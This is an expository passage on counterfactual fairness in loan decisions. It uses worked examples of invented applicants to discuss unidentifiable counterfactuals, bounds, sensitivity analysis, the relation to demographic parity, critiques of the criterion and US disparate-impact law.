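A score built from residuals is fair only if the causal equations behind it are right. Data can rule out some equations, but two sets of equations can fit every possible observation and experiment equally well and still imply different outcomes for a particular applicant had they belonged to another group. More data will not show which set is right, so an analyst has to test how much the verdict changes between them.

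### Clara and two models that fit the same data

Clara belongs to the disadvantaged group, earns 48 and has a debt ratio of 38. She scores 96 − 38 = 58, and Ana's lender approves her. Two analysts ask what would have happened to her in the other group. They agree on everything except the income equation:

First model: I = 50 − 10A + U₁

Second model: I = 50 − 10A + (1 − 2A)U₁

The two models have identical equations for group 0, but the second reverses the sign of U₁ for the disadvantaged group. That would make sense if, for example, U₁ measured assertiveness and employers rewarded it in one group and penalised it in the other. Both analysts assume that U₁ is independent of group and of U₂, and symmetric around zero, so that values of 8 and −8 are equally common.

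Incomes in the disadvantaged group are then 40 + U₁ in the first model and 40 − U₁ in the second. Because U₁ is symmetric, these have the same distribution. Debts and scores depend on U₁ only through income, so they match too. An experiment that somehow assigned people to groups at random would also give the same results under both models, as would one that set people's incomes. Yet the models disagree about Clara:

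| | Clara, actual | If A = 0, first model | If A = 0, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred U₁ | | 8 | −8 |
| Income | 48 | 58 | 42 |
| Debt ratio | 38 | 29 | 37 |
| Score | 58 | 87 | 47 |
| Decision | approve | approve | refuse |

In the first model, belonging to the disadvantaged group costs Clara 29 points. In the second, it gains her 11 points and the loan.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) calls a counterfactual identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible interventions are enough to compute it. Clara's counterfactual does not meet this definition. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the same point about race, arguing that even if researchers could randomise it, they could not falsify assumptions about individual counterfactuals.

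The example assumes U₁ is symmetric only for simplicity. If both groups had a few very high earners, the data would rule out the second model, because it would give one group a few very low earners instead. But an analyst could replace it with a model that reverses the ranks, so that the top earner in one group would have been the bottom earner in the other. Such a model fits any pair of income distributions.

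The two models are also the ends of a range. Silva lets a person have one background value for each group, with a correlation ρ between them that no experiment can measure. The first model has ρ = 1 and the second has ρ = −1. If the background values follow a normal distribution, Clara's expected score in the other group is 67 + 20ρ, which falls below the cut-off of 50 only if ρ is below −0.85. Ana's is 67 + 5ρ, which never falls below 62. With a standard deviation of 10, Ana's chance of approval in the other group would be at least 74 percent for any ρ, while Clara's could range from 0 to 100 percent. The verdict on Clara's case therefore depends on the assumed value of ρ, while the claim that Ana's refusal was unfair does not.

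Most people would probably consider a strongly negative ρ implausible, since the skills that raise pay in one group usually raise it in the other. That judgement is reasonable, but it isn't based on the data. Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls such assumptions metaphysical because they have some implications that no experiment could falsify. Dawid still accepts that counterfactuals have uses.

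*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) shows that yes-or-no variables raise the same problem. Suppose that half of each group has a steady job. Group membership could affect nobody's job, if half of the people would have a steady job in either group and the rest would have one in neither. It could also affect everybody's, if each person would have a steady job in one group but not the other. Both cases fit the data, as does any mixture of them.

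### Bounds on the unfairness

An analyst can calculate the range of answers that the data allow instead of choosing one model. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) does this for a known graph with no hidden common causes. It proves that the counterfactual is identifiable unless the applicant's description includes a mediator. An auditor can therefore work out how the approval rate would change for the whole disadvantaged group, but not for the members who earn 48. Definition 5 uses the applicant's whole file, which nearly always contains mediators.

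Let M be the mediators and W the inputs that group does not affect. If the analyst knows the whole file, the bounds on the applicant's chance of approval in the other group simplify to

lowest value of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, M = m, W = w) over all m

highest value of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, M = m, W = w) over all m

These are the lowest and highest chances of approval that the lender gives anyone in the other group who shares the applicant's W. Subtracting the applicant's actual chance gives bounds on the unfairness. Wu, Zhang and Wu allow a tolerance, τ, of 5 percentage points. The decision is fair if both bounds lie within τ of zero, and unfair if both lie more than τ above zero or both lie more than τ below it. Otherwise, the data cannot determine whether it is fair.

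The bounds were tested on 100,000 records simulated from a fully known model. The figures below are in percentage points for four types of applicant.

| Type | Lower bound | Upper bound | True unfairness | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 39.9 | 32.8 | unfair |
| 2 | 17.7 | 47.1 | 46.7 | unfair |
| 3 | −8.2 | 14.7 | −3.8 | undetermined |
| 4 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 14.5 | unfair |

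The bounds always contain the true value. Type 3 was treated fairly, within the tolerance, but the bounds are too wide to show this.

At Ana's lender, the bounds are uninformative about individuals. Some members of group 0 have incomes and debts that earn approval and others do not, so any applicant's chance of approval in the other group could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same is true of any fixed cut-off if the mediators alone can decide the outcome. The method is more informative for a lender that relies mainly on features unaffected by group membership.

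Wu, Zhang and Wu also adjust a finished model's decisions until the bounds fall within the tolerance. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict who has a high income, this lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression from 77.2 to 69.5 percent. Using only features that sex does not affect lowered accuracy to 66.9 percent. They also tested the residual method (Level 3) on their simulated data, whose true equations were not additive. For one type of person, changing the group moved the chance of a favourable prediction by 100 percentage points, although the method is meant to make predictions fair.

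*PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the bounds to path-specific fairness and to graphs with hidden common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) states that the bounds can be expected to widen as the analyst makes fewer assumptions.

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, allow the direction of some arrows in the causal graph to be unknown. They sort the features into those group membership definitely affects, definitely does not affect, and might affect. They then calculate bounds for every combination of the uncertain features. In a simulation, the bounds contained the true value for all four types of person, but three of the four ranges included zero and so could not show which group the model favoured.

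### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

A sensitivity analysis supposes that a hidden factor exists, gives it a strength and recalculates the result. For Ana, the obvious candidate is parental wealth, which may account for part of the income gap of 10 thousand. If group membership itself causes only x thousand of the gap, and still adds 4 points of debt, the first income model gives her a score in the other group of

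47 + 2.5x

She would get the loan as long as x is at least 1.2. Under that model, the verdict changes only if parental wealth and similar factors explain more than 8.8 of the 10 thousand. The second model gives her 10 points less, 37 + 2.5x, so x would have to be at least 5.2 for her to get the loan.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study hidden factors that affect two features at once, such as an illness that lowers a person's income and raises their debt. The residuals of the two features are then correlated, whereas the usual method assumes that they are not. Their procedure has five steps:

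1. Fit the causal equations with no correlation and build a fair score, f, from the residuals.
2. Choose a correlation p and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to generate each person's counterfactual file.
4. Calculate the residuals of that file with the old equations, as an unsuspecting lender would, and score them.
5. Compare the result with the person's actual score.

The measure of counterfactual unfairness is the average squared difference over n people,

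CFU = (1/n) Σ (f(ε̂ᵢ) − f(ε̂ᵢ′))²

where ε̂ᵢ stands for the residuals of person i's actual file and ε̂ᵢ′ for those of the counterfactual one. If the original equations were right, CFU is zero. With more than two features, the analyst sets a limit, p_max, on the size of every correlation and searches for the combination that makes CFU largest. The analyst can also work backwards, from an unacceptable CFU to the smallest p_max that produces it, and ask experts whether a hidden factor could be that strong.

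Kilbertus and colleagues applied the method to the law-school data and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute in both. At every strength of unmeasured confounding they tried, the fair predictor's CFU stayed below the unfairness of ordinary models, whether or not those models used race as an input. However, the comparison favors the fair predictor, because they measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much the predictions changed when a person's race changed.

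In a linear model like Ana's, a hidden factor of this kind would change path-specific results but not the full counterfactual, so only the path-specific results need this test. Suppose that an extra thousand of income lowers the debt ratio by 0.7 points, but a hidden factor makes the effect look like 0.5. Of the 9-point gap in average debt ratios, 7 points then pass through income and 2 come directly from group, instead of 5 and 4. The total is still 9, so Ana still scores 72 under the full counterfactual. But if the lender objects only to the extra debt that her group carries at the same income, her corrected score is 45 instead of 47.

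The method could not have uncovered the disagreement about Clara, because it still assumes that a person's residuals are the same in both groups.

### A score that is nearly fair in several models

If experts propose different causal models, a lender might want a score that is fair in all of them, but exact fairness in every model is too strict a requirement. A fair score must treat Clara like a member of group 0 with an income of 58 and a debt ratio of 29 under the first model, and like one with an income of 42 and a debt ratio of 37 under the second. A score that is fair in both must therefore give those two people the same result, although the first is far more able to repay. Each additional model forces more applicants to share a score, until everyone must receive the same one.

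Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore settle for approximate fairness. They require that in each model j

|f(x, a) − f(xⱼ′, a′)| ≤ ε

where xⱼ′ is the file that the person would have had in the other group according to model j. If a model gives only probabilities for that file, the condition must hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To train the score, they minimise

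average prediction error + λ × Σⱼ average of max(0, |f(x, a) − f(xⱼ′, a′)| − ε)

The penalty counts only the part of each gap that exceeds ε, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Under the lender's original score, Clara's gap is 29 points in the first model and 11 in the second, so with ε at 5 points her penalty is 24 + 6 = 30.

Russell and colleagues object to averaging the models' answers, though it would be simpler, because the result might be badly unfair in every model and a regulator may want to know the worst case. Clara's two counterfactual scores average 67, which would hide the possibility of a refusal.

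They tested the method on the law-school data, using the same two models whose equations conflicted in the 2017 experiment. As they tightened ε, the predictions lost accuracy and approached those of a model that predicts the same grade for everyone. They accepted a predictor if it met the condition for 95 percent of people in both models, so someone like Clara could be among the 5 percent for whom it wasn't met.

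A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked where the list of candidate models should come from. The method can't protect applicants against a model that nobody thought to include. It is most useful when the lender and its critics have each proposed a specific model and disagree about which is right.

### Sampling graphs instead of choosing one

With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for graphs that fit the correlations in the data, to propose plausible ones. The analyst first states any restrictions, for example that nothing in the file can cause a person's race. The procedure then draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and runs the algorithm on it. The algorithm often leaves the direction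 of some arrows open, so the procedure lists every graph with every arrow's direction settled that is consistent with the output. The procedure repeats these steps for up to 100 samples. The analyst then fits linear equations for each graph, generates everyone's counterfactual file and runs the model on it.

Two figures summarise the audit under each graph:

positive switch rate = people whose prediction changes from 0 to 1 ÷ people whose actual prediction is 0

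negative switch rate = people whose prediction changes from 1 to 0 ÷ people whose actual prediction is 1

If a lender codes approval as 1, the positive switch rate is the share of refused applicants it would have approved had they belonged to the other group. The more this rate varies across causal graphs, the more the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

In a simulation with 1,000 records, one of the classifiers had a positive switch rate of 21 percent when the analyst placed no restrictions on the causal graph, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 68 percent. Specifying that the protected attribute came before the other two variables raised the rate to 60 percent, with an interval from 50 to 71. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of those variables lowered it to 0.3 percent, with an interval from 0 to 5. A narrow interval therefore shows that the remaining graphs agree, but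 the restriction could still be wrong.

Valério and colleagues also used two real datasets:

- COMPAS contains court records from Broward County, Florida, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The test set had 1,230 defendants. With restrictions in place, 27 to 42 percent of the White defendants whom the classifiers expected not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The interval for each classifier was no more than 5 points wide.
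- On Adult, with 48,842 records and sex as the protected attribute, the audit without restrictions suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. With restrictions, it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The analysis used only 10 samples, and the paper reports 29 distinct partial graphs but 16 complete ones, which is impossible.

On both datasets, the restrictions made the graphs differ more in which variables race or sex affects, but reduced the uncertainty in the switch rates. An audit should therefore report the spread of the verdicts as well as any measure of how much the graphs differ.

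The method assumes that there are no hidden variables, and it fits only one kind of equation to each graph. However, different equations for the same graph can give completely different switch rates. At the first invented lender, members of the disadvantaged group earn 30, 40 or 50 and need 45 for approval. Under the ordinary equation, they would earn 40, 50 or 60 in the other group. One of the two refused types would be approved, and the approved type would stay approved, so the positive switch rate is 50 percent and the negative rate is 0. If U₁ changes sign between groups, as in the second model for Clara, they would earn 60, 50 or 40. Both refused types would be approved and the approved type would be refused, so both rates are 100 percent.

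### Applicants the lender never observes

Lenders see repayment only for the loans they make. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses data from a consumer lender that funded 44.9 percent of applications, and 2.0 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. If the lender had funded every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 0.9 percent, if none of the additional loans had defaulted, to 56 percent, if all of them had. The true rate is surely nearer the lower figure, but the lender's records alone are not enough to determine it.

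Selection can also distort the causal equations. At the first invented lender, group 0 earns 10 thousand more on average than the disadvantaged group. But approved borrowers earn 50 or 60 thousand in group 0 and exactly 50 thousand in the disadvantaged group, so the average gap among them is only 5 thousand. An analyst who fitted the income equation only to borrowers would miss half the effect of group. A lender can avoid this part of the problem by fitting the income and debt equations to all applicants, since it has those figures for the people it refused, and treating only repayment as missing.

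One common way to model repayment is to train on funded loans alone. Other methods use those loans to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. The 2021 study tested these methods on partly simulated data, where every outcome was known, and concluded that lenders must account for the missing outcomes both when building a model and when evaluating it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness, and separates the true value of a fairness measure into the part the lender observes and the bias from predicting the rest. A lender could also grant small loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, which would cost money but provide repayment data in place of an assumption.

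*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that an audit should at least refer to the people on whom the lender will use the model, not just those in its training data. The analyst must still choose a population from which to estimate the effect of group membership. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML …* quotes an example from Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His White counterpart might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 after adjusting for the racial gap at that school, or a 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. An analyst faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to estimate Ana's income penalty from the lender's applicants, her town or the whole country.

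### What an audit report should disclose

Kasirzadeh and Smart ask analysts to say what they give up by choosing one set of counterfactual worlds over another. For a loan audit, that means adding the following to the record of what the change of group stands for:

- The graph, with the reason for each arrow and for each one left out, and a note of which arrows came from an algorithm.
- The equations, including how a person's background in one group relates to their background in the other, and the results under at least one rival that fits the data equally well.
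- The number of applicants for whom the models agree that the decision was fair, the number for whom they agree that it was unfair, and the number for whom they disagree.
- The strength that a hidden factor would need in order to reverse the main findings.
- The population behind each equation, the share of applicants with no repayment record, and the method used to fill the gap.
- What each interval covers. An interval for sampling error does not cover doubts about the graph, and an interval across graphs does not cover doubts about the equations.

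Ana's entry could read: "Ana was refused. She would have been approved in the other group if group membership causes at least 1.2 thousand of the 10 thousand income gap under the first income model, or at least 5.2 thousand under the second." Clara's could read: "Clara was approved. In the other group, she would have been approved under the first model and refused under the second. No available data can show which model is correct."

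## What the criterion implies for approval rates, default risk and welfare

Adopting counterfactual fairness would greatly change the approval rates of Ana's lender. Suppose that U₁ and U₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, independently of group and of each other. The ordinary score then approves 71 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group. The fair score, 50.5 + 2.5U₁ − U₂, approves 51 percent of each.

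Demographic parity requires exactly this equality, and a lender can check it without a causal model. If demographic parity always agreed with counterfactual fairness, lenders would not need to draw causal graphs or infer background variables.

### The claim that the two criteria are the same

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, try to prove that each criterion leads to the other. To get from counterfactual fairness to parity, they assume that the background variables are independent of group. The argument then runs:

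P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | A = a′) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

The first equality comes from averaging Definition 5 over everyone in group a. The second holds because U has the same distribution in both groups, so setting everyone's group to a′ gives both groups the same distribution of scores. The third holds because setting the group to a′ changes nothing for people already in it.

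In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and define its output as the background variable U. This output is independent of group, as U should be, and a prediction equal to U cannot change when group changes. They acknowledge that this works because they are free to choose the causal model.

They also offer a simple recipe for parity, which rescales each person's score s within their group:

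fair score = μ + σ(s − μₐ)/σₐ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for everyone, and μₐ and σₐ are those for the person's group. Ana's score of 43 is 7 points above her group's average of 36, and Tom's score of 57 is 8 points below his group's average of 65. The recipe gives her about 58 and him about 41, close to the 57.5 and 42.5 from the causal equations. In Rosenblatt and Witter's tests, two recipes of this kind beat all three levels of Kusner and colleagues' method on fairness and accuracy. However, their version of Level 1 used every feature except the protected attributes, which is fairness through unawareness.

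### Where the two criteria come apart

Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in 2024 that neither criterion implies the other in general.

A counterfactually fair score can produce unequal approval rates if it uses an input that differs between the groups but would stay the same if an applicant's group changed. Parents' wealth is one such input if the change of group begins with the applicant's first job, as it does for Ana. Suppose that 60 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group have parents who own a home, and that a lender approves exactly those applicants. Changing an applicant's group would not change the decision, but the approval rates are 60 and 30 percent. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof does not cover this lender, because a permitted input is correlated with group. Path-specific variants can also produce unequal approval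 rates, because they deliberately leave some of the group's influence in place.

Parity can also hold without counterfactual fairness. Silva's counterexample is a score that measures how far a person's X lies above or below their group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. This score has the same distribution in both groups. Whether a particular person would keep the same score in the other group again depends on ρ, the unmeasurable correlation between their backgrounds in the two groups.

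The fair score gives Clara 72.5. If the second income model is true, she would earn 42 in the other group, and the lender would give her 32.5 and refuse her. The approval rates are equal whichever model is true, so the lender cannot tell from them whether the score is fair to Clara.

Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter err in their converse by treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. The town-and-country lender described earlier approves both groups at equal rates, so under their construction each of its decisions would count as a background variable and would therefore stay the same if the applicant belonged to the other group. In fact, the lender would reverse every decision. The construction shows only that someone who knows nothing about the causes can always invent a model in which a parity rule is fair.

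Unequal rates can also arise when the file leaves a background variable uncertain, as Kusner and colleagues noted in 2017. Suppose a lender approves people whose estimated reliability, K, is at least 0.8. Reliability has the same distribution in both groups, but the part of income due to luck has a standard deviation of 6 in group 0 and 15 in the disadvantaged group. Income is weaker evidence of reliability in the disadvantaged group, so the estimates there stay closer to zero, and the lender would approve 4 percent of that group compared with 16 percent of group 0. A lender could follow the FairLearning algorithm and still get this result. It does not contradict the proof, because the score is only approximately counterfactually fair.

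The part of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument showing that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity remains useful. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of the Berkeley case in which nothing affects both sex and the other variables, and concludes that a valid test for parity is also a test for counterfactual fairness there. If an auditor accepts that assumption for a lender, unequal approval rates show that the lender fails the original criterion, though equal rates do not show that it passes.

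### Other group measures

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider cases where the link between group and recorded repayment comes from a flaw in the data. Which group measure matches counterfactual fairness depends on the flaw. Of the lending examples below, the one about the bank's customers is theirs and the other two are invented.

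| Flaw in the data | Example in lending | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Staff record late payments more strictly for one group | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | The data omit some of one group's good borrowers | Equalized odds: equal approval rates among people who repay, and among people who default |
| Selection on the features | People choose the bank partly because of their finances and group | Calibration: equal repayment rates among approved people, and among refused people |

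In these settings, fairness need not reduce accuracy for the people whose repayment the lender wants to predict. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under either kind of selection, the most accurate counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate model for a population without the selection. For selection on the outcome, this also requires the overall repayment rate to be the same in both populations. They don't prove this for measurement error, but they simulated it on the Adult census data with an invented protected attribute. The fair model was less accurate than an ordinary model on the flawed data (77 percent against 83) but more accurate on the corrected data (82 percent against 80).

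These matches rest on two assumptions. The first is that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes the town-and-country lender. The second is that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that group has no effect on the outcome. The second assumption is reasonable if the lender's records are wrong, but it is false for Ana, because her group lowers her income, which affects whether she can repay.

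### When group membership causes default

Kusner and colleagues accept that their criterion can rule out a perfect forecast. In their example, a qualified applicant gets the job unless they belong to the disadvantaged group and the person hiring is prejudiced.

Suppose that people with jobs always repay their loans and people without jobs always default. Each group has 100 qualified job applicants, of whom 20 apply to a prejudiced employer. The employer hires the 20 from group 0, who would repay, and rejects the 20 from the disadvantaged group, who are left without jobs and would default. A lender with a perfect forecast would approve the 20 who were hired and refuse the 20 who were rejected, and so would treat people differently because of their group.

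Even a lender that knew which employers were prejudiced would have to treat all 40 alike. It could either approve them all and have 20 default, or refuse them all and turn away 20 people who would have repaid. The FairLearning algorithm predicts repayment as closely as it can within that limit.

Ana and Tom show a milder form of the same conflict. Tom earns more and has a lower debt ratio, yet the fair score approves her and refuses him. To quantify the risk, we can assume that the ordinary score predicts repayment correctly, that a score of 50 means a 10 percent chance of default, and that every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. We can also assume that the lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a score of 50.

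| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt ratio | 42 and 41 | 46 and 35 |
| Chance of default | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Lender's expected result | loss of 240 | gain of 200 |
| Decision by the ordinary score | refuse | approve |
| Decision by the fair score | approve | refuse |

Under the fair score, the lender also approves members of the disadvantaged group whose chance of default is between 10 and 15.5 percent, and no longer approves members of group 0 whose chance is between 6.3 and 10 percent.

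### The real-risk objection

A lender can object that Ana's risk is real, whatever caused it. If she defaults, the lender loses money, and she may be left with a debt she can't pay and a worse credit record. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends the usual practice of estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike. An accurate score for Ana would still be 43. Corbett-Davies and Goel would even use protected attributes if that made the estimates more accurate. But their approach would fault a lender that judged people by neighbourhood while ignoring their income and credit history, because it could refuse creditworthy minority applicants even if its scores matched the default rates in each neighbourhood.

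Defenders of the criterion reply that an accurate score can reflect unjust treatment. If employers and earlier lenders had treated Ana as they treat members of the other group, she would have scored 72 and her chance of default would have been about 5 percent. The current lender did not cause the other 7 percentage points of her risk, but by refusing her it denies her a loan on top of the pay she has already lost.

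That answers the claim that refusing her a loan is fair, but not the claim that the loan might hurt her, which Silva considers a better-motivated criticism than the technical ones. He gives the example of a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score does not remove their prejudice, so Silva asks whether the lender is doing such an applicant a favour "given that the risk is real". He answers that a higher chance of failure does not make failure certain, and suggests using an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases before ranking the remaining applicants by their fair scores.

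Ana would pass such a screen if it rejected ordinary scores below 40. But the screen brings back some of the unfairness. A member of her group with an ordinary score of 38 would fail it, but would have scored 67 and passed in the other group. Silva's compromise therefore does not meet Definition 5, though it may be sensible.

He also proposes that society share the cost of failure, through public funds, charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. A payment of 240 would cover the lender's expected loss on Ana. It wouldn't lower her chance of default, so a scheme meant to protect her would also have to reduce what she owes if her income falls short.

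Kusner and colleagues discussed a similar case in 2017 after a reviewer asked what happens when discrimination continues after a fair decision. They admitted that banks might find it unfair to be required to lend at rates that do not match the chance of success. They hoped that more loans would produce more successful businesses owned by women, which would gradually weaken the customers' prejudice. This prediction about society needs its own evidence, because the loans could strengthen the prejudice if most of the new borrowers fail.

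Tom objects on different grounds, because he loses a loan that he would probably have repaid, though he may have done nothing to harm Ana. The criterion does not require the lender to reject him. The lender could approve both of them by lowering the cut-off for the fair score to 42.5, but it would then also accept members of Ana's group with ordinary scores as low as 28 and a 19 percent chance of default. Counterfactual fairness identifies the unfair part of a score, but leaves open whether Tom, the lender's shareholders or taxpayers should bear the loss from removing it.

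### A theorem about dominated policies

The objection so far is that fairness requires sacrificing other aims. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that policies meeting any of several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, are almost always worse for everyone's stated aims than some available alternative. They call such policies strongly Pareto dominated.

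Their main example is a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants. Some decision-makers care only about how many students graduate, while others also value admitting more students from a disadvantaged group. The best counterfactually fair policy admits every applicant with the same probability. Another policy, with the same number of places, admits more students from the disadvantaged group and results in more graduates.

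The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each decision-maker assigns a value to approving each applicant, based on the applicant's file, and judges a policy by the total value of its approvals.
- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth approving at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree only about how to weigh one group against another.
- There is a limit on the share of applicants who can be approved, and every group includes some people worth approving.
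- The values vary continuously, without large clusters of tied applicants. For counterfactual fairness, the value of a person's actual file must also leave some uncertainty about the value of the file they would have in the other group. (Formally, the values in the different groups have a joint density.)

Under these conditions, the result holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants. Exceptions exist, but a distribution drawn at random by any smooth procedure has zero probability of being one. The theorem guarantees that a better alternative exists, but the improvement could be tiny.

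Lending can violate the second assumption. A bank that counts expected profit considers a loan to Ana worse than no loan, while a community organisation may consider it worthwhile. The theorem does not cover such disagreement. It also excludes anyone who values equal treatment across the two worlds for its own sake, because that value cannot be assigned to any single applicant's file.

Ana's equations also violate the last assumption. Every member of the disadvantaged group would score exactly 29 points more in group 0, so one score determines the other. The fair policy approves members of the disadvantaged group who score at least 35.5 on the ordinary formula and members of group 0 who score at least 64.5. At those cut-offs, the chances of repayment are about 84 and 94 percent, respectively. Suppose a decision-maker wants as many loans repaid as possible but counts each loan to the disadvantaged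 group as worth an extra 9 percentage points of repayment. No other policy with the same number of loans is better for that decision-maker. The policy is therefore not dominated among people who value repayment and differ only in how much extra weight they give the disadvantaged group. If everyone instead agreed that loans to people who score under 50 are not worth making, they would all prefer the policy without those loans.

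Nilforoshan and colleagues recognise an exception when group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, but consider it unusual because group membership is likely to affect different people differently.

### Why the best fair policy can be a lottery

If any file in one group has some probability of corresponding to any file in the other, fairness requires a lottery in which every file has the same chance of approval. Suppose the highest chance of any file in either group is 80 percent. The applicant with that file must also have an 80 percent chance, on average, in the other group. Since no file there exceeds 80 percent, the average can reach 80 only if every file in that group has exactly that chance. The same reasoning in reverse then gives 80 percent to every file in the original group.

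This argument applies to every feature except those that group membership does not affect. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, a fair policy could select students by age alone and would have to ignore their test scores.

Ana's lender would likewise have to approve everyone at the same rate if chance partly determined each person's income and debt in the other group, so that any file was possible there. Its useful fair score depends on the assumption that U₁ and U₂ stay exactly the same across groups. A lender could settle for approximate fairness instead. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the results in a new version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and maintain in a footnote that the spirit of their critique applies to approximate criteria too. But the lottery argument requires exact equality, so it does not show how much would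 be lost under a tolerance of a few points.

### Replies and alternatives

Later work has responded to parts of the theorem. Anthis and Veitch argue that accuracy on biased data is the wrong thing to protect, but their result doesn't apply when group membership causes default. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that a policy that serves decision-makers' values badly is not necessarily a bad policy if those values are unfair. But it also gives an example in which every policy that counterfactual fairness permits seems intuitively unfair.

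Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy a model loses when the analyst removes the influence of group membership along each causal path, and compare that loss with the reduction in the gap between groups. Across several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. They note that researchers who find little or no conflict often study equalized odds or calibration, which are easier to reconcile with accurate prediction.

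Their figures do not measure the accuracy lost under Kusner and colleagues' criterion. In Plečko and Bareinboim's simplest example, with a single mediator such as income, a fully fair model must ignore the mediator. Kusner and colleagues let a model use the part of income that group membership does not explain, as Ana's fair score does with U₁, so it loses less accuracy. A path-by-path measure is still useful to a lender willing to permit some paths, because it shows which restriction reduces accuracy the most.

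Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and write the aims directly into the policy. A lender would estimate the effects of each loan, decide how much weight to give lending to a disadvantaged group, and choose the policy with the best expected result. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise allow that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. This approach still needs causal estimates, and people have to agree on the weight. But they would have to choose it openly, whereas the fair score at Ana's lender implies an extra 9 percentage points, though no one decided that this was the right amount.

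## What discrimination law asks of the comparison

Courts also ask how an applicant would otherwise have been treated, but they usually examine the lender's conduct rather than everything that led up to the application. A US lender commits disparate treatment if it treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. The standard question is whether the lender would have made the same decision if the applicant's race or sex had been different. The attribute flip test, which changes only the recorded group, closely resembles this question. Ana's lender passes that test.

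The full counterfactual also changes Ana's income and debt, so it detects disadvantages that come closer to disparate impact, in which an unjustified neutral practice falls harder on a protected group. Until July 2026, the official commentary on US credit rules described a test that comes down to three questions:

1. Does a neutral practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
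2. Does the practice meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender reasonably meet that need as well by less disparate means?

If the background variables are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, Ana's lender approves 71 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group, a clearly disproportionate effect. But if its score predicts repayment correctly, the lender can point to a business need. The counterfactually fair score would equalise the approval rates, but it predicts repayment less accurately, so the lender could argue that it doesn't meet the need as well. Ana could therefore lose a disparate-impact claim even though her group membership lowers her score by 29 points.

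Her claim would be stronger if the lender gave income too much weight, as in the earlier example where repayment records supported only 1.5 points per thousand of income instead of 2. Correcting the weight would reduce the gap between the groups from 29 points to 24, but it would also make the scores less spread out. If the lender then moved the cut-off to approve as many people as before, the approval rates would still be about 71 and 30 percent, so the correction would not count as a less disparate alternative, which has to change the decisions.

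| Comparison | Closest legal question | What a court would also consider |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Disparate treatment | Whether the lender deliberately used a proxy |
| Approval rates by group | The first step of disparate impact | Business need and alternatives |
| Path-specific counterfactual | Whether a disparity comes from a legitimate criterion | Whether the lender gives that criterion too much weight |
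| Full counterfactual | No exact equivalent, but it covers neutral criteria, as disparate impact does | Business need and alternatives |

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Whether Ana could bring a disparate-impact claim now depends on the kind of loan and the state she lives in. The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test".

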